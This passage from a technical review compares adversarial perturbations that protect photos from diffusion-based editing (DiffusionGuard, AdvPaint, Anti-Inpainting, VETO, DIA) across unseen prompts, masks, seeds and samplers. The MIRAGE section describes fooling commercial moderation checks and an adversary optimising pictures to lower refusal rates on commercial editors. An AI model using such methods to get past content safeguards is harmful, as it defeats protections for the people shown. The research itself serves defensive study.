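The penalty is harder to estimate on InstructPix2Pix. The full-denoising attack fell by 0.060 there, the encoder attack by 0.010 and EditShield by 0.037. Subtracting either of the smaller falls from the first gives a penalty of about 0.02 to 0.05. The subtraction also assumes that new instructions affect every perturbation equally, but a strong perturbation's effect can fall further than a weak one's. Gu and colleagues also seem to have run every method for 20 updates. Salman and colleagues used 200, with twice the perturbation limit, so the benchmark may understate their attack's effect.

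AdvDM shows no penalty by this measure on Stable Diffusion 3, where its drop of 0.018 was smaller than the encoder attack's. AdvDM draws a new timestep and new noise for each update, which may keep it from fitting one editing path. The noise-prediction error may also depend less on the instruction than the finished edit does. The benchmark can't separate these explanations.

### What averaging over noise adds

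Gu and colleagues also varied the number of continuations, K. The table shows LPIPS for SPIN.

| K | Stable Diffusion 3, original | Stable Diffusion 3, new | InstructPix2Pix, original | InstructPix2Pix, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.570 | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.692 | 0.532 |
| 4 | 0.673 | 0.570 | 0.697 | 0.554 |
| 8 | 0.648 | 0.583 | 0.705 | 0.553 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, increasing the number of continuations (K) from one to four did not change LPIPS under new instructions. PSNR fell from 14.6 to 14.0 decibels, a slight improvement because lower is better here. SPIN already beat every other method in the benchmark with K = 1, so its lead on this editor comes from estimating the finished edit rather than from averaging.

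Averaging mattered more on InstructPix2Pix, where four continuations raised LPIPS under new instructions from 0.515 to 0.554. Eight were no better, which fits the diminishing returns in the earlier example with made-up gradients. The improvement put SPIN slightly ahead of the encoder attack, which uses no instruction and scored 0.549. SPIN's lead was clearer on SSIM (0.42 against 0.49, lower is better).

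Gu and colleagues did not run the obvious comparison, which would replace the K noise samples with K different instructions. It would take somewhat more computation, because each instruction needs its own first sampling step. TDAE comes closer to averaging over instructions, since it repeatedly searches for a nearby text embedding that defeats the current perturbation. But Zhang and colleagues tested TDAE only with each picture's original instruction, so its effect under new instructions is unknown.

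### Where the measures disagree

LPIPS and the success rate often lead to opposite conclusions on Stable Diffusion 3. AdvDM's LPIPS hardly changed under new instructions, but its success rate fell from 84% to 68%. The encoder attack's LPIPS fell, while its success rate rose from 58% to 67%. Under the original instruction, Mist had a much higher LPIPS than the encoder attack (0.525 against 0.325) but a slightly lower success rate.

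A high LPIPS shows only that an edit has changed, and the changed edit may still succeed. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that perturbations can even make edits match the prompt better. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* therefore introduced the success rate, which counts an edit as a failure if the result doesn't carry out the instruction or has serious flaws unrelated to it.

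The success rate in this benchmark is also hard to interpret, because the judges see the original picture, the instruction and the edit of the protected picture, but never the edit of the unprotected one. If the editor can't carry out an instruction at all, the failure counts as a success for the protection. Gu and colleagues report no failure rate for unprotected pictures, so nobody can tell how much of a 67% success rate is due to the perturbation. On InstructPix2Pix, an old editor that makes many mistakes even on unprotected pictures, every method scored between 77% and 94%.

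The two methods that don't use an instruction also moved in opposite directions on Stable Diffusion 3. Under new instructions, the encoder attack's success rate rose nine percentage points and EditShield's fell ten. With 500 edits under the original instructions and 2,500 under new ones, changes this large are unlikely to be chance. AdvDM's penalty for using a single instruction is 25 points measured against the encoder attack and 6 measured against EditShield. For the full-denoising attack, the same two comparisons give a penalty of 11 points and a gain of 8. The success rates therefore don't provide a usable estimate of the penalty.

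An average over five instructions also doesn't show how often an adversary who tries all five would succeed. With SPIN, edits on Stable Diffusion 3 failed 85% of the time under new instructions. If the failures were independent, all five edits would fail for only 44% of pictures, and the adversary would get at least one usable result for the rest. Failures probably cluster on certain pictures, which would make the protection better than this estimate. Gu and colleagues have the data to count the pictures for which every edit failed, but they report only averages.

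### What a fair test needs

The new instructions may be easier or harder to disrupt than the original ones. A researcher could separate this difference from the loss of effectiveness caused by optimising under the wrong instruction by computing a perturbation under each of several instructions and testing every perturbation under all of them. *Anti-Diffusion* did this with two prompts for fine-tuning. Each instruction would also need results for unprotected pictures, random noise and a perturbation computed without an instruction.

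The instructions should also include the kinds of edit that people fear. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 300 artificial pictures. A third of the edits are ordinary, a third would defame the person shown and a third add graphic violence. Half of each group change the existing scene, and the other half put the subject into a new one. The paper reports success rates for unprotected pictures and tests five perturbation limits from 4/255 to 32/255. Both people and an AI judge rate the edits.

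They used the benchmark to compare methods that handle the unknown instruction differently. DeContext, the method of Shen and colleagues, draws from a pool of 60 instructions during optimisation. *VETO* uses an empty instruction. It targets the attention between the user's photograph and the emerging edit, and maximises

H = −Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · log Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from location i in the edit to location j in the photograph. A second term does the same in the other direction. Maximising H spreads the attention evenly, so the model can't pick out the details it needs. DeContext instead lowers the total amount of attention that goes to the photograph.

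The table shows the percentage of edits that people judged successful for the adversary, so lower percentages mean better protection. FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit are recent open editors. Grebe and colleagues chose a perturbation limit for each method and editor to balance the strength of the protection with how visibly it changed the picture.

| Method | Instructions used | FLUX.2, same scene | FLUX.2, new scene | FIBO-Edit, same scene | FIBO-Edit, new scene |
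|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 89 | 89 | 86 | 59 |
| Encoder attack | None | 11 | 7 | 59 | 41 |
| EditShield | None | 13 | 6 | 38 | 29 |
| DeContext | Pool of 60 | 38 | 51 | 20 | 35 |
| VETO | Empty | 1 | 7 | 13 | 17 |

On both editors, DeContext protected pictures less well against edits that moved them into a new scene than against edits within the same scene. On FIBO-Edit, the adversary's success rate was 20% for same-scene edits and 35% for new scenes, even though unprotected pictures were harder to move into a new scene. These rates were 23% and 59% of those for unprotected pictures. A protector who had tested only same-scene edits would have overestimated the protection. The encoder attack was not weaker against new scenes on FLUX.2, but on FIBO-Edit it did much worse than DeContext against same-scene edits.

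VETO's results show that a perturbation can work well against many instructions without averaging over any. They don't rule out a benefit from using a pool of instructions, because VETO and DeContext also differ in their objective, the layers they attack and the noisy input they use. One experiment narrows the difference by giving VETO an objective like DeContext's while keeping the empty instruction. With this change, the AI judge found that 8% of edits on FLUX.2 succeeded, compared with 31% for DeContext at eight times the perturbation limit. DeContext did better on FIBO-Edit, where 15% of edits succeeded at a slightly higher limit, compared with 29% for the modified VETO.

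DeContext may also have needed more updates. The main comparison used 100, so each of the 60 instructions was drawn less than twice on average. With 800 updates, the number in DeContext's original version, the success rate on 30 FLUX.2 pictures fell from 40% to 7% at a limit of 32/255. But the perturbation became much more visible, as the LPIPS between the original and the protected picture rose from 0.21 to 0.51. The 800 updates also took over 22 minutes per picture.

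Another problem with AI judges is that they can be stricter than people, which makes protection look better than it is. For EditShield on FIBO-Edit with the same scene, the AI judge counted 11% of edits as successful, while people counted 38%. For unprotected pictures in the same test, the judge counted 67% and people counted 86%. Gu and colleagues used different judges and required two of them to agree that an edit had failed, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

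### Commercial editors

Many recent editors interpret requests with a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. In a commercial editor, the developer adds a system prompt, a standing set of directions, to the user's instruction. *DiE-VL* (2026) therefore requires protection to work with both unseen instructions and unseen system prompts. A system prompt could matter even for a perturbation that targets only the part of the model that processes the picture, because in many vision-language models, text placed before a picture affects how the model represents it.

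Nasery and colleagues made perturbations on a small open version of FLUX.2, with a limit of 16/255, using TDAE, BlurGuard and both of Salman and colleagues' attacks. The perturbations spoiled edits on the open model but had little effect on commercial editors. In June 2026, GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine still produced high-quality pictures, although some didn't follow the instruction. The encoder attack failed along with the others, so the choice of instruction can't be the main reason, and the perturbations evidently didn't carry over to the commercial models.

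Their own method, MIRAGE, avoids the editing model altogether. Commercial services check uploaded pictures for prohibited content before editing them, and MIRAGE perturbs the picture so that the check rejects it. The protector collects examples T of prohibited content, such as sexual images, and solves

maximise the sum over models i of the mean similarity between Fᵢ(x + δ) and Fᵢ(y), with y in T, over all δ within the limit,

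where each Fᵢ is an open model that turns pictures or text into vectors. The method also raises the scores of open moderation models. No instruction appears in the objective. If the service rejects the picture itself, the adversary's wording makes no difference.

MIRAGE caused more than 88% of requests to fail on each of the three services. The tests used 148 pictures with one instruction each, and all 48 photographs of people had the instruction "Put this person inside an office". The tests therefore don't measure how often the same picture would stay protected against several different requests. A service that processes the picture and the instruction together might respond differently to each request.

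The protection also depends on a check that the provider can change without notice. An adversary who optimised a picture against a similar set of open models cut the refusal rate on Gemini and Grok to 12.5%, but the optimisation damaged the picture so much that an AI judge no longer recognised the person. Editing the picture with an open model on one's own computer avoids the check.

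## Masks, seeds, samplers and reference images

Besides the prompt, an adversary chooses a mask, a random seed, a sampler, a number of sampling steps and a guidance strength. These choices vary less than prompts do. Two people who want to keep the same face will draw similar masks, and every seed selects noise from the same Gaussian distribution. A protector can therefore sample likely values at random while computing the perturbation. In the experiments so far, this has reduced but not eliminated the perturbation's loss of effectiveness on new masks.

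### Why a new mask weakens a perturbation

An inpainting model receives a copy of the picture in which everything outside the kept part is blank. If the mask M is 1 in the kept part and 0 elsewhere, the encoder computes

E((x + δ) ⊙ M),

where ⊙ multiplies picture and mask pixel by pixel. Blanking deletes any perturbation outside the kept part, which is why *Structure Disruption* (2025) argues that perturbing whole pictures works poorly against inpainting. It also means that the encoder attack, which depends on neither the prompt nor the timestep, does depend on the mask.

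A new mask changes what surrounds the perturbation, even where the perturbation survives. The denoising network also takes the mask as an input, so its gradient changes with the mask.

Before Stable Diffusion, *Markpainting* (2021) described a perturbation for inpainting networks that is meant to work with any mask. If the target is plain red, an attempt to remove a person from the image leaves a red patch.

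### DiffusionGuard

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, assume that the protector and the adversary agree on the sensitive part of a picture, such as a face, but draw different masks around it. The protector solves

maximise the mean of ‖ε̂(z_T, T, ∅, M, x + δ)‖² over random masks M, over all δ within the limit,

where T is the highest timestep, z_T is pure noise and ∅ is an empty prompt. The perturbation makes the first noise prediction as large as possible, so each update needs only one pass through the denoising network.

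The objective targets the first step because an inpainting model already produces a detailed face there, whereas an ordinary text-to-image model begins with a coarse layout. The inpainting model probably does this because its training rewards copying the kept part of the picture. In a test with one fixed mask, this objective beat AdvDM's loss and the full-denoising attack's loss on most measures.

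Each update uses a new mask, which the program makes as follows:

1. Trace the outline of the protector's mask.
2. Move every point on the outline by a random amount, smoothed so that neighbouring points move together.
3. If a point lands outside the original mask, put it back on the nearest part of the outline.
4. Fill in the new outline, and repeat the procedure a set number of times.

The random masks can therefore only shrink. This suits an adversary who wants a new background, because keeping too much of the old one restricts the edit. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, masks larger than the head made the model continue the dark hallway behind the man.

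The benchmark has 42 pictures, mostly celebrity portraits. Each picture has ten prompts and five masks. The protector uses one mask, which comes from a segmentation program. The other four are unseen by the protector and are hand-drawn, either with a circular brush or as simple shapes. All methods had a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 90 seconds of computing time.

The table shows how much each method lowered three scores relative to edits of unprotected pictures, so larger numbers mean better protection. CLIP directional similarity measures whether the picture changed in line with the prompt. ImageReward is a model trained on human preferences. Each cell gives the result for the seen mask, then the average for the unseen ones.

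| Method | CLIP directional similarity | CLIP similarity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-denoising attack | 3.23 → 0.99 | 2.26 → 0.42 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| AdvDM | 0.63 → 0.02 | 0.11 → −0.25 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| DiffusionGuard | 5.45 → 2.45 | 3.60 → 1.67 | 0.44 → 0.24 |

The full-denoising attack, optimised for one mask, kept between 19% and 31% of its effect on unseen masks, while DiffusionGuard kept between 45% and 55%. DiffusionGuard's transfer gap was still larger on every measure, because its effect on the seen mask was much stronger. On unseen masks, DiffusionGuard protected images less well by both CLIP measures than the full-denoising attack did on its own mask, but slightly better by ImageReward.

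Most of the loss seems to come from optimising for particular masks, rather than from the hand-drawn masks being harder to protect against. AdvDM and two related methods perturb the whole picture without using a mask, and their effect on directional similarity fell by an average of 0.3, compared with 2.2 for the full-denoising attack and 3.0 for DiffusionGuard. However, their effect was also weaker to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

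Deleted pixels probably explain only part of that loss. Choi and colleagues drew the unseen masks to contain the same sensitive region, so much of the perturbation should still reach the model. The new surroundings and the new mask input must also contribute to the loss.

Sampling masks improved every measure on unseen masks and made little difference on the seen one. DiffusionGuard also outperformed the other methods when Choi and colleagues gave them the same random masks, so mask sampling does not explain its whole lead. With a perturbation limit of only 4/255, DiffusionGuard scored 23.16 for directional similarity on unseen masks, about the same as the full-denoising attack's 23.30 at 16/255.

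Choi and colleagues also enlarged two masks to an average of 26% bigger than the protector's. DiffusionGuard's directional similarity was 20.71, compared with 22.07 for the full-denoising attack and 21.29 for the best of the other methods. A larger mask leaves the whole perturbation in place, which may be why training on smaller masks is enough. This test has no score for unprotected pictures, so it shows how the methods rank but not how large the effect is.

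PSNR would have been a misleading measure of the main results. AdvDM and DiffusionGuard had similar scores on unseen masks (13.4 and 13.2 decibels), but AdvDM hardly reduced how well the edits followed the prompt.

### Replacing the object instead of the background

An adversary may also keep the background and replace the person. The model then never receives the perturbation on the face, so only the perturbation on the background can disrupt the edit. *AdvPaint* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is designed for both cases. It draws a box around the object, enlarges the box's height and width by a factor of 1.2, and optimises one perturbation inside the box and another outside it.

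Both perturbations aim at cross-attention and at self-attention, which matches locations in the picture with each other. The protector maximises

Σ_ℓ ( ‖ΔQ_cross‖² + ‖ΔQ_self‖² + ‖ΔK_self‖² + ‖ΔV_self‖² ),

where Δ is the difference between the perturbed and the clean picture in layer ℓ. The keys and values of cross-attention don't appear because they come from the prompt. Like DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint optimises only at the highest timestep.

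The optimisation used a plain noun as the prompt, such as "A gorilla", and the tests used 50 prompts per picture. When the adversary used prompts to replace the object with a different one, the FID was 348 with a mask that followed the object's outline and 290 with a box-shaped mask. Prompts that described the original object, and so resembled the optimisation prompt, gave 331 and 275. The new text did not weaken the protection by this measure, though each set of prompts may have a different FID even without a perturbation.

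AdvPaint also worked when the prompt for a new background didn't mention the subject. FID was 291 with the outline mask and 356 with the box mask, compared with 144 and 154 for the encoder attack. Neither test mask matched the enlarged box, so these results also cover a modest change of mask.

### Trying several seeds

The easiest response to a failed edit is to run it again with another seed. SPIN kept its lead on seeds that the optimisation hadn't used, but an adversary who tries many seeds needs only one successful edit. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed the perturbation in *Anti-Inpainting* for this situation.

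First, they record the internal features F of the denoising network for the clean picture under many noise samples. They compute the average F̄ and the typical distance R from it. Each update then has three steps:

1. Widen or narrow the mask by a random amount, and draw new noise.
2. If the perturbed picture's features are already further than τ · R from F̄, discard this noise and draw again, up to a maximum number of attempts.
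3. Otherwise, change the perturbation to increase ‖F − F̄‖².

The protector sets a threshold τ for selecting noise samples, so that the optimisation concentrates on noise for which the perturbation doesn't work yet. This selection resembles the adaptive weights of Wang and colleagues, which shift effort towards the cases where an attack is weakest. A middle value of τ worked best, because too low a value discards useful samples and too high a value discards almost none.

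Guo and colleagues optimised their perturbations with an empty prompt and an automatic mask, then tested them with new prompts and hand-drawn masks. They used Choi and colleagues' benchmark and 100 CelebA-HQ celebrity faces. In a second test, the adversary kept the most successful of 5 edits on the benchmark and 20 on the faces. Each cell shows the first test's result, then the second's. Higher LPIPS and lower PSNR mean better protection.

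| Method | LPIPS, benchmark | LPIPS, faces | PSNR, benchmark | PSNR, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 16.5 → 20.0 | 17.9 → 20.6 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.58 → 0.43 | 0.59 → 0.39 | 14.8 → 18.0 | 15.9 → 18.2 |
| Anti-Inpainting | 0.60 → 0.41 | 0.59 → 0.47 | 12.9 → 17.7 | 14.7 → 15.6 |

Every method looked weaker when the adversary could choose among several seeds. On the benchmark, Anti-Inpainting's lead over DiffusionGuard shrank from 1.9 decibels to 0.3, and DiffusionGuard overtook it on LPIPS. On the faces, where the adversary had 20 attempts, the lead grew from 1.2 decibels to 2.6. Selecting difficult noise may help against persistent adversaries, but the benchmark and face results conflict.

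The comparison between one edit and the best of several is also uncertain. On the faces, Anti-Inpainting's facial likeness score fell from 0.74 to 0.48 when the adversary could pick the best of 20 edits. Having more edits to choose from should have raised the score, so the two tests probably differ in some other way, or the selection used a criterion unrelated to likeness.

### Editors that run the sampler backwards

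Some editing methods use DDIM inversion instead of random noise. Like the purification method UDAP, they run DDIM backwards from the picture to a noisy code z_T, but they then denoise that code under a new prompt. Inversion uses no random seed, but the perturbed picture influences every step of it.

*DIA* introduces two attacks on inversion. DIA-PT pushes the final noisy code away from the picture's clean code:

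maximise ‖z_T − E(x + δ)‖² over all δ within the limit.

DIA-R also runs the sampler forwards again and pushes the reconstructed image away from the perturbed one. Both use 10 sampling steps, 20 updates and a limit of 0.05. They compute the gradient one sampling step at a time, so they need only 6 to 7 GB of GPU memory.

The tests covered nine pairs of inversion and editing methods, with four kinds of inversion among them. In seven pairs, both attacks lowered the score for how well the edit matched the prompt. For one pair, DIA-R lowered the score from 25.5 to 15.1. For plain DDIM editing, DIA-R lowered it from 25.7 to 23.5, while PID, an encoder attack, lowered it further, to 21.2.

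For the other two pairs, none of the seven perturbations tested lowered the score by more than 0.1. Both pairs use Prompt-to-Prompt, an editor that reuses the original picture's attention maps. After ordinary inversion, this editor often lost the original content even from unprotected pictures, so the adversary gained little. After "direct inversion", which corrects the difference between the backward and forward runs, the editor gave similar results with and without a perturbation. An adversary who knows this can choose that pair.

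### Step counts, samplers and guidance

In *DIA*'s own measurements, its attacks lost most of their effect at 1,000 steps, though they remained more effective than the other attacks. *DIA* still describes them as robust at that number of steps. The table gives the drop in CLIP similarity to the prompt, compared with unprotected pictures edited with the same number of steps.

| Method | 20 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
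|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 2.05 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Encoder attack | 2.97 | 1.83 | 1.35 |
| DIA-PT | 4.91 | 2.49 | 1.53 |
| DIA-R | 3.92 | 2.64 | 1.51 |

When the number of steps rose from 20 to 1,000, DIA-PT lost 69% of its effect and the encoder attack lost 55%. The encoder attack's formula contains no steps, so the longer runs themselves must cause much of the loss. DIA-PT's additional loss may come from optimising for only 10 steps. Using 20 steps in the optimisation strengthened DIA-R but weakened DIA-PT. Neither DIA attack draws the number of steps at random, which would be the direct way to prepare for a different number of steps.

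DiffusionGuard depended much less on the step count, at least over a narrower range. Between 25 and 75 DDIM steps, its directional similarity stayed between 18.9 and 19.1 on the seen mask and between 21.3 and 22.1 on the unseen ones. Switching the sampler to DPM-Solver lowered its score on unseen masks to 17.5, where a lower score means better protection. AdvDM's score also fell, from 24.3 to 19.4, so most of the change came from the sampler. DiffusionGuard's lead over AdvDM narrowed from 2.4 to 1.9.

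Guidance strength can matter even though the perturbation stays the same. Let Δ_c and Δ_∅ be the changes that a perturbation causes in the predictions with and without the prompt. The guided prediction then changes by

Δ_∅ + g · (Δ_c − Δ_∅).

If the perturbation changes both predictions equally, the guidance scale g does not directly alter its effect at that step. If it changes only the prediction without a prompt, the guided prediction changes by (1 − g) · Δ_∅, which at g = 7.5 is 6.5 times as large as Δ_∅ and has the opposite sign. Choi et al. and Jeon et al. both optimised at a single prompt and edited with default settings, so their results don't show how much protection would change if the adversary changed g.

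### When the picture is the condition

Like InstructPix2Pix, an inpainting model receives its input picture without added noise at every denoising step. So do models that sharpen a low-resolution picture and many models that take a reference image. In these cases the perturbed input is the condition, and the text can change while that input stays fixed.

Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024), studied how a perturbation in such a condition affects a whole run. They found that shifting the average of the initial noise by 10% could make a model produce a blank image. Their attack therefore pushes the average of the predicted noise in one direction, so that small shifts add up from step to step.

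A perturbation computed at one timestep has less effect at distant ones. Yu and colleagues fitted the effect at timestep i of a perturbation computed at timestep t with the formula

1 / (1 + exp(−2.08 + 9.2 · |t − i| / T)).

By this formula, about half the effect remains at a distance of a quarter of the range, and about 8% at half the range. The curve was fitted only to effects at the highest timestep, so using it elsewhere is extrapolation.

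The most damaging timestep also depends on a tradeoff between error growth and network stability. An error introduced early in sampling has more steps in which to grow, but the network's predictions are more stable at the high noise levels of those early steps. Across two inpainting and sharpening models from one family and a third model for sharpening, the most damaging timestep was near 0.8 · T. This fits the advantage of attacking high timesteps in other kinds of editing and is close to the first step that DiffusionGuard attacks.

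The inpainting tests also compared optimising the perturbation at one timestep with averaging over many. All perturbations had a limit of 8/255, and the FID without a perturbation was 10.6. After 70 updates, drawing timesteps uniformly gave an FID of 33.4, favouring the vulnerable ones gave 44.9, and using only the most vulnerable one gave 52.5. After 1,000 updates, favouring the vulnerable timesteps gave 63.4, overtaking the single timestep at 59.2.

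Yu and colleagues did not vary any text. Guo and colleagues later tested the method on inpainting with new prompts and masks, and its LPIPS was the lowest of seven methods on both sets of pictures. A strong effect at every denoising step evidently doesn't ensure that a perturbation will work with a new mask or prompt.

Spatial controls such as depth maps are another obstacle, because editing software often computes the map from the picture with a separate network. A perturbation can affect the diffusion model through this input only if it changes the map, so the protector would have to include that network in the optimisation.

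### Which settings a protector can sample

The practical difference between these settings lies in how well the protector can guess their range and how much each new sample costs.

| Setting | Likely values | Cost of drawing a new one at each update |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A known Gaussian distribution | Almost none |
| Mask | Shapes around the same object | Almost none |
| Guidance strength | A single number within a limited range | One extra pass through the denoising network |
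| Sampler and step count | A short list of common choices | Up to a whole run of the sampler |
| Prompt | Open-ended text | Low, but the distribution is a guess |
| Editing software | Unknown and changing | Another model to load and run |

Sampling masks takes little compute, but the protector still has to choose which distribution to sample from. DiffusionGuard only shrinks its masks, while Anti-Inpainting also grows them, and neither imitates the brush strokes and rectangles used in the test. This mismatch may partly explain why DiffusionGuard lost about half its effect on unseen masks. Sampling masks more like the ones people draw would take no more compute.

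Zhang and colleagues surveyed protective perturbations and found that researchers still test most methods against adversaries who adapt little or not at all. Masks and seeds would be a good starting point for harder tests, because a program can try thousands of combinations and count the pictures for which every edit fails.
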